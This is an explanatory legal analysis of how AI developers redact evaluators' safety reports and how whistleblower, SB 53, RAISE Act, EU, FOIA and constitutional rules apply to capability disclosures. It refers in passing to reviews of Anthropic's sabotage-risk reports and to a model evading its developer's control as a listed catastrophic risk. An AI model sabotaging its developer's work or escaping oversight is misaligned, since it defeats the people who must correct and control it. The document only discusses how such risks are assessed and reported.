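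SEC Rule 21F-17 bars anyone from impeding a person who wants to contact SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by trying to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC first used the rule against a company's confidentiality terms in 2015, when the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 over a form that told witnesses in internal investigations not to discuss the investigations without the legal department's approval. The SEC has also applied the rule to private companies. In July 2024 whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI, alleging that its agreements had required employees to get consent before giving information to federal authorities. OpenAI said its policies protected employees' right to make such disclosures.

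California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has protected AI whistleblowers since 1 January 2026. It covers employees of leading developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The act limits catastrophic risks to listed kinds, such as a model escaping its developer's control, that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a broader bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, does not appear to have become law.

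Suppose a safety researcher has confidential data showing that AI has doubled the pace of research, while her company tells investors that the effect is small. She can give the data to the SEC in confidence. If the company had instead told investors nothing false and broken no law, the federal immunity wouldn't help her, because she would have no violation to report. The California law might still help her, but only if she could connect the acceleration to one of its listed risks.

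British law is broader in that it protects workers who disclose a danger to health or safety even if nobody has broken the law. They must reasonably believe that the information shows such a danger, and they must believe that disclosing it is in the public interest. Subject to further conditions, they can disclose it to a member of the House of Commons despite any confidentiality clause. In the European Union, whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

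### METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic

METR's November assessment, which put Anthropic's recent progress at about twice its earlier rate, is the best-known case of a developer withholding an evaluator's evidence. METR's agreement with Anthropic let the company redact any nonpublic information, which covers much more than trade secrets and could include facts that are merely embarrassing.

In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. It freely published its main conclusions about risk, along with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR said the table and notes in the text covered every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. For its separate review of the August risk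 report, METR likewise said it had described every important redaction.

Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." This reason fits the statutory definition of a trade secret quite well. A passage's secrecy has economic value if the passage would help a rival develop models faster and the rival can't find the information elsewhere. The agreement is also good evidence of reasonable measures to keep the information secret. But Anthropic was relying on a contract, so it didn't have to show that each passage met the definition. Readers can use a table of the missing evidence to see where the gaps are, but not to judge whether the contents would have helped a competitor.

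The redactions matter more because the evidence was ambiguous. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it. Other experts might have read it differently. According to Brinsa, METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

### How earlier reviews handled redactions

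Anthropic had made much smaller cuts a year earlier, when it published a report on whether its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models might sabotage its work. It gave METR both the full and redacted versions and asked for public comment on the redactions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed the redactions by what kind of information Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether it had balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether the missing information was material to METR's disagreements with the report.

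Anthropic had removed details from the public report about how it filtered data and trained models, how its models differed between generations, and how its research was going. It marked each cut. METR agreed that competitors could plausibly benefit from the details and thought publishing them would do little for safety or transparency. It asked for a summary of one important piece of evidence on how Anthropic had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between models. Anthropic then added to the report that it had shared an estimate of the increase in effective computing power with METR, along with some information about how the two Opus models differed. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, again covered the redactions.

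Under other arrangements, readers learned less about what was missing. OpenAI reviewed METR's report on GPT-5 before publication. Lucas Sato of METR later listed the cuts in an online comment: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. Sato said none of the cuts affected METR's conclusions or tone.

In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a joint pilot. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies had no right to approve the final publication, but each could redact or anonymize its own nonpublic information. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions. Until a company approved the use of its information, it could also leave the pilot without public notice.

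A developer can also keep evidence from readers without redacting anything. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had no marked redactions for METR to assess, but it relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that it only summarized. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* did not consider whether leaving out the underlying evidence was appropriate. The number of redactions is therefore a poor basis for comparing reports. For example, Anthropic redacted far more of METR's evidence in November, but METR had also seen far more by then.

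### The UK committee's request

On 27 November 2026 Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the complete assessment. Faisal (2026), in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*, reported that the company had until 4 December to provide it or explain each redaction.

Anthropic refused on the day of the deadline. Pip White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the missing information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could accelerate other developers. White didn't use the term "trade secret" or go through the redactions one by one. White accepted that withholding the information "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and described this as a trade-off Anthropic was still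 assessing.

Anthropic has to give fuller reasons when it wants to keep information out of American court records. In Anthropic's copyright dispute with a group of authors, the *Order on Sealing Motions in Bartz et al v. Anthropic PBC* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California required a party to list every passage it wanted to redact and, for each one, to state the interest at stake, the injury that publication would cause and why a smaller redaction wouldn't be enough. The order shows that a company can justify individual redactions without publishing their contents, although the rule doesn't bind anyone answering a parliamentary letter.

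Byrne (2026) replied the same day, in a letter with the same title as White's, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to a committee in private. He also said Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that developers were putting competition ahead of public safety.

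Like other House of Commons select committees, the committee can send for "persons, papers and records," and trade secrecy doesn't automatically excuse a refusal. If someone disobeys a formal order, the committee can report them to the House, which can declare them in contempt. But the House hasn't fined anyone since 1666 or imprisoned anyone since 1880. In 2019 it admonished Dominic Cummings, a political campaigner who had refused to give evidence, and took no further action.

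Committees also can't enforce an order against people or papers abroad. METR and Anthropic's head office are both in California. The committee could probably summon White, but that would help only if someone in Britain had the report or could get it. Byrne's letters made requests and did not announce a formal order.

Parliament can be forceful when the documents it wants are in the UK. In November 2018 another Commons committee learned that Ted Kramer, the founder of an American app company, was visiting London with internal Facebook documents from a lawsuit, which a California judge had sealed. A parliamentary official went to Kramer's hotel with an order to produce them, and he eventually handed them over. The committee published about 250 pages the following month.

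That episode gives Anthropic a reason to worry about handing over material in confidence. The committee can agree to take evidence in private, and the House can punish a member who leaks it. But parliamentary privilege would prevent Anthropic from suing if the committee decided to publish the material. The committee's promise is therefore weaker legal protection than a contract with METR, even if the committee would very likely keep its promise.

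### Can outsiders trust a redacted finding?

Anthropic's best argument is that it can't undo publication. If the evidence shows how to automate part of AI research, competitors will use it, and some of them may take less care over safety. Publishing it would also be at odds with Anthropic's call in September for the industry to slow down. Anthropic did let an outside group see the evidence, publish its own estimate and criticize the company. If evaluators could publish everything they saw, developers would probably show them less. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, according to Brinsa. He also acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

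An evaluator's conclusion can't fully replace the evidence, as METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report shows. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. It agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had had to rely only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report. Outsiders can't check the redacted parts of METR's own work in the same way.

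Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can form their own views and readers can tell careful evaluators from those too friendly to the companies. She adds that developers learn about each other's safety practices mainly from public documents, because sharing them privately is socially and legally difficult. Information that helps rivals can therefore also help safety, for example by showing them how to monitor their models. Cotra accepts that some redactions are unavoidable.

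METR wrote in the pilot report that it depends on good working relationships with companies, and that this affected how hard it pushed back on redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor especially relevant. METR stood by its conclusions, but a second evaluator with access to the same evidence would give readers more reason to trust them.

Anthropic's case is strongest for passages that explain how it automated particular tasks, and weaker for evidence about the size of the acceleration, which Anthropic could often round, combine or publish a few months late. Byrne's request for a private copy avoids the main harm Anthropic described, since competitors wouldn't see the report unless someone leaked or published it. If Anthropic refuses again, it will need to explain why it can trust METR's staff with the evidence but not a parliamentary committee.

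## Redacting or challenging a report that the law requires

No law required METR's November assessment, so Anthropic could redact it for any reason its contract allowed. A developer has less freedom to redact a report that the law requires. California has required reports on catastrophic risk since January 2026, New York will require them from 1 January 2027, and the European Union has its own rules.

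### What developers must publish or submit

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which also protects AI whistleblowers, places most of its reporting duties only on large frontier developers. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

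A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks, including how it defines capability thresholds and decides whether a model has reached them. By the time it deploys a new model, it must publish a transparency report that summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally.

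New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely follows California's law. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* treats the two states' requirements for frameworks and transparency reports as identical, but the amended text (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*) requires a developer to describe its framework "in detail". The regulator, a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, can also add reporting requirements.

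The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. The developer must test such a model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Under that chapter, developers also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached. Neither state requires such a forecast.

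| Duty | California | New York | EU Act and code | Covers models used only internally? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish; review yearly | Same | Full copy to the AI Office; public summary if needed to assess or reduce risk | Yes in both states; partly in the EU |
| Report on a new model | Publish by deployment | Same | Full report to the AI Office by market launch; public summary if needed | No |
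| Summary of internal-use risks | To the state every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Same, but the office must agree to any other schedule | No separate duty | Yes |
| Serious incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Yes in both states; unclear in the EU |
| Notice that a model passes the computing threshold | None | None | Within two weeks | Probably, even before release |

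The EU column is uncertain because the Act mostly applies once a developer puts a model on the EU market. Under its preamble, some models that companies use purely for internal processes are exempt, but models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties.

The two states require a transparency report when a developer deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party for use. Giving a model to a third party mainly to develop or evaluate it doesn't count. Anthropic therefore needed no transparency report for Model 2, and wouldn't need one just because METR had tested it. That exclusion doesn't fit the release of Mythos Preview to about 40 organizations for security work, because they were using the model to protect their systems.

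These laws also barely cover some important capability milestones, such as AI doubling the pace of research. New York uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, which includes only large-scale harm from a model that helps with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack largely unsupervised, or evades control. A developer would have to report the doubling only if its assessment linked faster research to one of these dangers, for example because there was too little time left to test whether a model would evade control.

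California nearly adopted a more open system. The July 2025 version of the bill would have made developers publish their assessments of internal use, with redactions, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The committee also proposed making developers disclose when a model exceeded a capability threshold. Under the final act, developers send the state summaries of their internal assessments, and the public learns of a crossed threshold only if it appears among the results in a transparency report.

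### Permitted redactions

SB 53 allows redactions "necessary to protect the frontier developer's trade secrets", its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or "to comply with any federal or state law". New York's list is the same. Anthropic's safety policy also allows it to redact commercially sensitive information that isn't a trade secret, so the company couldn't rely on that policy alone to redact a report that SB 53 requires. The word "necessary" suggests that a company shouldn't redact a whole paragraph if removing one number would protect the secret.

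The developer must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction in the published version, as far as it can without defeating the redaction's purpose. It must also keep the redacted information for five years. Neither state requires advance approval of redactions or gives readers a procedure for challenging them. The attorney general can sue a large developer for publishing a document that doesn't comply, and the retained information would then show whether the stated reason for a redaction was true.

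Under the EU code, a developer may remove material from its public summaries to keep its safeguards effective and to protect "sensitive commercial information", a broader category than trade secrets. But the AI Office gets the model report without redactions, except where national security law requires them.

### A one-page report, passage by passage

Suppose a large developer is about to release a model and has written this page for its transparency report:

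1. The model solved 58 of 80 tasks in our private hacking test, against 31 for its predecessor.
2. We counted a task as solved if any of 20 attempts succeeded. Four copies of the model shared the work, using the prompts and software below.
3. We conclude that the model has crossed our threshold for helping a moderately skilled attacker break into a well-defended company.
4. A filter blocks 97% of the attacks in our tests. It misses requests that a user splits across several accounts in the way described below.

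| Passage | Decision under SB 53 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Keep | Rivals can't build anything from it, and customers will soon learn roughly how capable the model is |
| Test method | Remove the prompts and software; keep the 20 attempts | The details are probably a trade secret and could help attackers |
| Threshold finding | Keep | It is the result the act asks for, and a weak trade secret |
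| Safeguard | Remove the way around the filter; keep the 97% and the fact that a weakness exists | Publishing the method would endanger the public |

The number of attempts has to stay in the report because the score means little without it. If a model had a 6% chance of solving each task on any one attempt, and the attempts were independent, it would solve about 71% of the tasks within 20 attempts, which is close to the reported 72.5%. A reader who thought the model had tried each task once would badly overestimate its reliability.

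The developer could explain its two redactions by writing, "We removed the prompts and software used in testing, which are trade secrets and could assist attackers. We removed one known method of evading our filter, to protect public safety." Saying only that it had removed "proprietary information" would probably be insufficient, because the developer could say more without revealing the redacted material.

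A developer could avoid marking redactions by writing a shorter page. The act asks for summaries, so leaving out the prompts needn't count as a redaction. The developer could even replace the exact score with "most of the tasks". This is a gap in the redaction rules, because they apply only to what a company has first put in the document. The main limit on a selective summary is the rule against misleading statements. For example, if the company kept the 97% but left out the known weakness, a reader could reasonably think the filter was better than it was.

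If the developer kept the model in-house, it wouldn't have to publish this page. It would have to give the state a summary only if it had assessed catastrophic risk from internal use.

### False and misleading statements

Both states bar frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks. Statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt.

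Unlike Rule 10b-5, these bans don't require that anyone bought or sold a security, or that the attorney general prove an intent to deceive. A statement the speaker believed can still break the law if it was unreasonable. But the bans cover only certain subjects, so a false claim about how fast a model writes code would fall outside them, however much it mattered to investors.

The penalties are small for the largest companies. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Anthropic earned about $1 million in revenue every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The penalty clauses name only large developers, even though the ban on misleading statements about risk applies to smaller ones too. Only the state can sue for these penalties, but investors in a listed company could use a misleading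 statement about risk in a securities suit, which may be the greater danger for the company.

### Safety reports as evidence in securities cases, and the reverse

Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, warn that the new laws will produce a detailed record that investors and regulators can compare with a company's other statements. Their main example is a shareholder suit against General Motors and its robotaxi company, Cruise. In October 2023 a Cruise car hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise suggested publicly that the car had stopped on impact, but it had to give regulators a fuller account. In March 2025 a federal judge in Michigan compared the two accounts and let key claims proceed. Pao and colleagues explain that the difference helped investors allege that the public statements were false and that the company knew it.

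The judge also ruled that investors could sue over the description "Level 4" autonomy, because an engineering standard defines it, but not over "fully driverless", which they would have understood to mean only that no safety driver was in the car. A developer's capability thresholds could work in much the same way as "Level 4", because a court can check whether a model met a definition the company has published.

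Suppose the hacking report above appears in May, and in August the developer's quarterly filing warns that its models "could in future" help people attack companies. Investors could quote the report's threshold finding to argue that the filing described an existing risk as hypothetical. Alphabet had the same problem with its risk factors after the Google+ fault.

A securities filing can also be evidence against a developer's safety disclosures. Suppose a prospectus tells investors that the developer's newest model runs the company's computer systems overnight without supervision, while its published framework promises that a person approves every important action. The attorney general could use the prospectus as evidence that the company wasn't following its framework. The developer can also violate SB 53 directly through a statement in a prospectus, because the law's ban on false or misleading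 statements isn't limited to safety reports.

Investors can't normally see the confidential summaries sent to the state, but they could seek the company's own copies during a lawsuit. Congress made this harder in 1995 by generally suspending the exchange of evidence in securities class actions until the judge rules on whether the case can proceed, so investors usually have to base their first complaint on public documents. The five-year retention period roughly matches the outer time limit for suing under Rule 10b-5.

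Directors may find it harder to say they didn't know about a problem. California requires large developers to let risk staff report dangers anonymously within the company, and to share those reports with officers and directors at least every quarter. A director accused of wrongdoing in a report doesn't receive it. Pao and colleagues expect plaintiffs to use similar internal reports under a new Connecticut law as evidence of what the company knew.

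They advise companies to use the same terms in all their statements, and to prefer plain, nontechnical language in public because it is harder to test against a standard. Using consistent terms is sensible. Avoiding technical language might reduce a company's legal risk, but it would make capability reports less useful. A developer does better to state its finding in defined terms and explain in plain words what it means.

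### Conflicts with confidentiality agreements

A developer's risk assessment often contains other people's secrets, such as test questions supplied by an evaluator or a collection of dangerous biology papers licensed from a data company. SB 53 lets the developer redact its own trade secrets but doesn't mention anyone else's. Martinez, writing for the American University Business Law Review, suggests that the developer could rely on a separate ground for redaction, which is compliance with federal or state law. That argument is fairly strong if publication would amount to trade secret misappropriation, but weaker if only a contract forbids it, because keeping a private promise isn't obviously the same as complying with a law.

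The redaction clause also covers only published documents. Martinez infers that a developer can't redact what it sends only to the government, such as its summaries of internal-use risk. The developer can still often leave a partner's secret out of a summary, but it has less freedom to do this in an incident report, which must explain what happened and why it qualifies as a critical incident.

Most confidentiality agreements allow disclosures that the law requires. But SB 53 also encourages some disclosures it doesn't require, such as reports of incidents involving smaller models, and it lets developers amend an incident report when they learn more. A clause that covers only required disclosures might not protect a company that volunteers information. The federal immunity for reporting suspected violations wouldn't either, since a routine risk summary usually doesn't report one.

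Martinez recommends an exception specifically for disclosures that the act requires or permits, perhaps with notice to the other party. The notice period has to fit the reporting deadlines. Ten days' notice can work with California's 15-day deadline, but not with New York's 72 hours. A better clause would let the developer report immediately and tell its partner as soon as it can.

### Whether a state can take a trade secret by publishing it

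The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without fair compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that this protection can cover trade secrets. Monsanto had spent more than $23 million on health and safety data for its pesticides and had given the data to the Environmental Protection Agency so it could sell the pesticides. Congress later allowed the agency to publish much of the data and to use it when considering rivals' applications.

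The result depended on when Monsanto had submitted each piece of data. Between 1972 and 1978 the law guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets, so Monsanto could reasonably expect the agency to keep them secret, and publishing data submitted in those years could be a taking. The law contained no such guarantee before 1972, and after 1978 Monsanto knew the new rules and submitted its data anyway in return for permission to sell its products. Even for data from the protected period, Monsanto couldn't stop publication and had to seek compensation afterward.

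A state can't always avoid a takings claim by announcing its disclosure rules in advance. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the federal appeals court in Boston blocked a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to list each brand's ingredients in order of quantity and allowed officials to publish the lists if this might benefit public health. The court held that the law was an unconstitutional taking, although the judges in the majority didn't agree on all the reasons. The lead opinion found that the companies had long relied on keeping their recipes secret and that the state was offering them nothing in return except the right to go on selling. In 2015 the Supreme Court gave this reasoning some support in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture*, a case about raisins, when it said that selling produce across state lines isn't a special government benefit.

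A state can therefore probably compel publication of a trade secret in some circumstances, but it may have to pay the owner. SB 53 mostly avoids the problem by letting developers redact trade secrets from what they publish. A takings claim would be strongest if California collected confidential summaries, then changed the law and published them, much as Congress did with Monsanto's data. The claim would be weak for a headline score or a threshold finding, because the developer would first have to show that these were trade secrets.

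### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits what a government can make a company say, even if the information isn't secret. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three standards that courts might apply to AI reporting laws.

The First Amendment test that is easiest for a state to meet comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require the missing information. Under *Zauderer*, a state can compel commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial", reasonably related to a substantial government interest and not unduly burdensome. The stricter *Central Hudson* test (1980) for commercial speech requires that a law directly advance a substantial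 interest and go no further than necessary. Strict scrutiny, the usual standard for laws that dictate what someone must say, requires a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law, and few laws pass it.

In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court considered a California law that made certain pregnancy centers tell patients about state-funded services, including abortion. The Court refused to apply the lenient standard, partly because abortion was "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". Companies have since argued that other disclosures are controversial. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that courts have struck down cancer warnings about acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk. But in 2019 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld a warning about radiation from phones carried in pockets.

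*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) is the closest precedent for a report that a company must write itself. California had required social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech, racism, misinformation and similar content. The Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny and blocked that requirement because it forced companies to take positions on politically charged questions. The court suggested that a state could still make companies disclose their existing moderation policies. California later agreed in a settlement not to enforce the disputed parts of the law.

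SB 53 falls somewhere between these examples because it involves both facts, such as a score or the number of attempts, and conclusions about catastrophic risk, which are judgments on a subject where experts disagree. The company also may not want to criticize its own product. California's best argument is that each developer chooses its own thresholds and then reports what it found. The state doesn't tell the developer how dangerous its model is, or require it to use the state's categories for anything as politically sensitive as racism.

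### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

The first major test concerns a different California law, AB 2013. According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), it requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post a summary of their training data covering twelve listed topics. The topics include the data's sources, its approximate size and whether it contains copyrighted or personal information. Unlike SB 53, AB 2013 has no clause allowing developers to redact trade secrets.

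xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* lists three claims: that the law compelled speech, took property without compensation and was unconstitutionally vague.

On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block enforcement while the case continued. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported that he criticized xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. According to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026), he accepted that training data could in principle be a trade secret but found that xAI hadn't shown that the law would expose one of its own.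 A developer that wants to protect a test method will therefore need to identify the method to the court, under seal if necessary, and explain how the required report would reveal it.

xAI's speech claim fared better than the result suggests. Bernal thought AB 2013 probably regulated commercial speech, because customers could use the information to compare models. But he applied *Central Hudson* instead of the more lenient *Zauderer* standard, and said it was too early to tell whether the law required more than necessary. According to Sokhansanj and Arnold, he saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on this claim.

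xAI appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. California answered in July that helping consumers choose between products was "classic commercial speech", as MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reported. The Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November and had published no decision by the 28th, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*.

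Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling for the company, now called SpaceXAI, could undermine other states' laws. If the judges decide only that AB 2013 requires too much detail about data, the ruling would have little effect on SB 53. But if they decide that required public disclosures about AI products aren't commercial speech, SB 53's transparency reports would probably face strict scrutiny. A win for California would be only limited help to SB 53, because a list of data sources is more clearly factual than a judgment about catastrophic risk.

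The commercial-speech argument is also weakest for models that nobody can buy. Customers can't compare an unreleased model with its rivals, so a state that wanted public reports on internal models would need another justification, such as public safety. California's SB 53 avoids much of this difficulty because its internal-use summaries go only to the state. Courts may accept a confidential report to a regulator more readily than a statement the company must make to the public. If a court struck down the public-reporting requirement, SB 53 is drafted so that its other duties would survive.

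### Enforcement and federal preemption

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on SB 53's redaction or false-statement rules. The earliest public dispute concerned a developer's duty to follow its own framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for a model with such strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

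The dispute gives companies a reason to write vaguer frameworks, or to keep their legal commitments separate from their voluntary ones. Anthropic separated them in December 2025, when it published a separate compliance framework for SB 53. Breaking a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy therefore doesn't automatically violate SB 53, although a misleading statement about that promise might.

Congress has not preempted these state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed the Commerce Department to identify laws that might unconstitutionally compel AI developers to disclose information, and asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national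 reporting standard that would override conflicting state rules. An executive order can't preempt state law by itself. That would take an act of Congress or a valid federal agency rule, so developers still have to comply with California's law and prepare for New York's.

California and New York can each designate a federal incident-reporting standard at least as strict as their own, and a developer that meets that standard then satisfies the state's reporting duty. Only New York would still require copies of the incident reports when the developer sends them to the federal government.

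## Whether the public can obtain capability reports held by government

The public's access to a capability report held by a government depends mostly on who produced each part and on what officials led the developer to expect when it submitted the report.

### A request to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation

Suppose a developer gives a 40-page report on an unreleased model to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the AI testing unit of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST says CAISI's work includes evaluations with defense and intelligence agencies. The report contains the model's test scores, the private tasks and prompts used to produce them, a planned release date, and an estimate that AI has made the company's research 1.8 times as fast. CAISI then runs its own coding and hacking tests, and its staff write a memo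 recommending that the Commerce Secretary ask the company to delay the release. On 1 February 2027, a reporter requests all these documents under FOIA.

CAISI has 20 working days to respond, until 2 March, and can take ten more in unusual circumstances, such as needing to consult another agency. If it misses the deadline, the reporter can sue. Many agencies are much slower. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the backlog of requests reached a record in the 2025 fiscal year, and that the Education Department took 171 days on average to complete a simple request. Delay doesn't always hurt the requester. If the developer launches the model in June and publishes its scores, CAISI can't still call those scores confidential in the autumn.

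CAISI might also refuse to say whether it has such a report, because confirming it would reveal that the model exists. Lawyers call this a Glomar response. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does something similar when it declines to confirm that it has received an application for an unapproved drug. CAISI would have trouble defending a Glomar response if the developer had already announced the testing.

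### Whether the report is an agency record

FOIA covers only agency records. The Supreme Court held in Department of Justice v. Tax Analysts (1989) that an agency must have created or obtained the document and must control it when the request is made. If CAISI stores a copy of the developer's report on its servers and staff have read and used it, that copy almost certainly qualifies. A clause calling the report company property wouldn't be decisive, because courts also consider how the agency used it.

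A capability report would not become an agency record if CAISI staff only read it on the developer's own computer. In Forsham v. Harris (1980), the Supreme Court held that the raw data from a federally funded diabetes study were not agency records because the private researchers had kept them, even though the government had a right to ask for them. Developers that worry about FOIA therefore have a reason to let officials read a report without giving them a copy. Any notes the officials take while reading would still be agency records.

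### Company submissions and the government's own results

Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information, but only if the agency obtained it from a person. Companies count as persons here, and federal agencies don't. The developer's 40 pages meet this condition, while CAISI's own test scores may not.

The closest precedent on government-made information is a 2010 ruling by the federal appeals court in New York that the Federal Reserve couldn't use Exemption 4 to withhold details of its emergency lending during the financial crisis. The banks had applied for the loans, but the judges thought the Fed had generated the details itself by deciding to lend. A reporter could make the same argument about a score that CAISI produced by running its own tests.

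The developer would answer that the score describes a secret product, which CAISI could test only because the company gave it access in confidence. It could cite a 2023 case about the Boeing 737 MAX, in which a passengers' group asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for the documents behind its decision to let the plane fly again after two fatal crashes. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, let the FAA withhold Boeing's submissions and any FAA comments that would have revealed their contents. By that reasoning, CAISI could remove the developer's prompts from its own memo, but a bare score seems less likely to reveal anything the developer submitted.

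A less well-known statute could still protect the score from disclosure. When a federal laboratory works with a company under a cooperative research and development agreement, the agency may withhold the results for up to five years if they would have been confidential commercial information had the company supplied them. The reporter should therefore request the testing agreement as well as the results.

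CAISI has published results for models it didn't receive in confidence, such as those from the Chinese company Z.ai, which releases its model weights publicly. NIST's website carries those assessments. CAISI has left more of the disclosure about American developers' systems to the companies. In September 2025, NIST (2025) reported that CAISI had helped find security problems in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, and referred readers to the companies' blog posts for the details. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), which relies on a Wall Street Journal report, describes an instruction in June to stop publishing evaluations. Such an instruction can end voluntary publication, but it doesn't create a FOIA exemption.

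### Trade secrets and commercial information under FOIA

The term "trade secret" is narrower under FOIA than under the Defend Trade Secrets Act. FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 4* explains that courts once used a broad definition from the Restatement of Torts, a legal reference work. The D.C. Circuit rejected that definition in Public Citizen Health Research Group v. FDA (1983), a case about safety studies of lenses implanted in the eye. It limited the term to a secret, commercially valuable plan, formula, process or device used to make or process goods, and required a direct link between the information and production. The lens makers' safety data did not meet this definition.

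A training method would probably qualify as a trade secret. The private tasks in the developer's report are less certain, because the company uses them to measure its product rather than to make it. The scores and the release date would not qualify. Although the lens makers lost on trade secrets, the court accepted that their data were commercial. Information that isn't a trade secret can still come under the second half of Exemption 4 if it is both commercial and confidential.

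The fullest recent discussion of "commercial" is the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Center for Investigative Reporting v. United States Department of Labor* (Johnstone, 2025). Journalists had asked for EEO-1 reports, in which federal contractors count their employees by job category, race and sex. The Labor Department withheld 16,755 reports filed by 4,141 contractors that objected. The court ordered their release, holding that information is commercial only if it was made to be bought and sold or describes an exchange of goods or services for profit.

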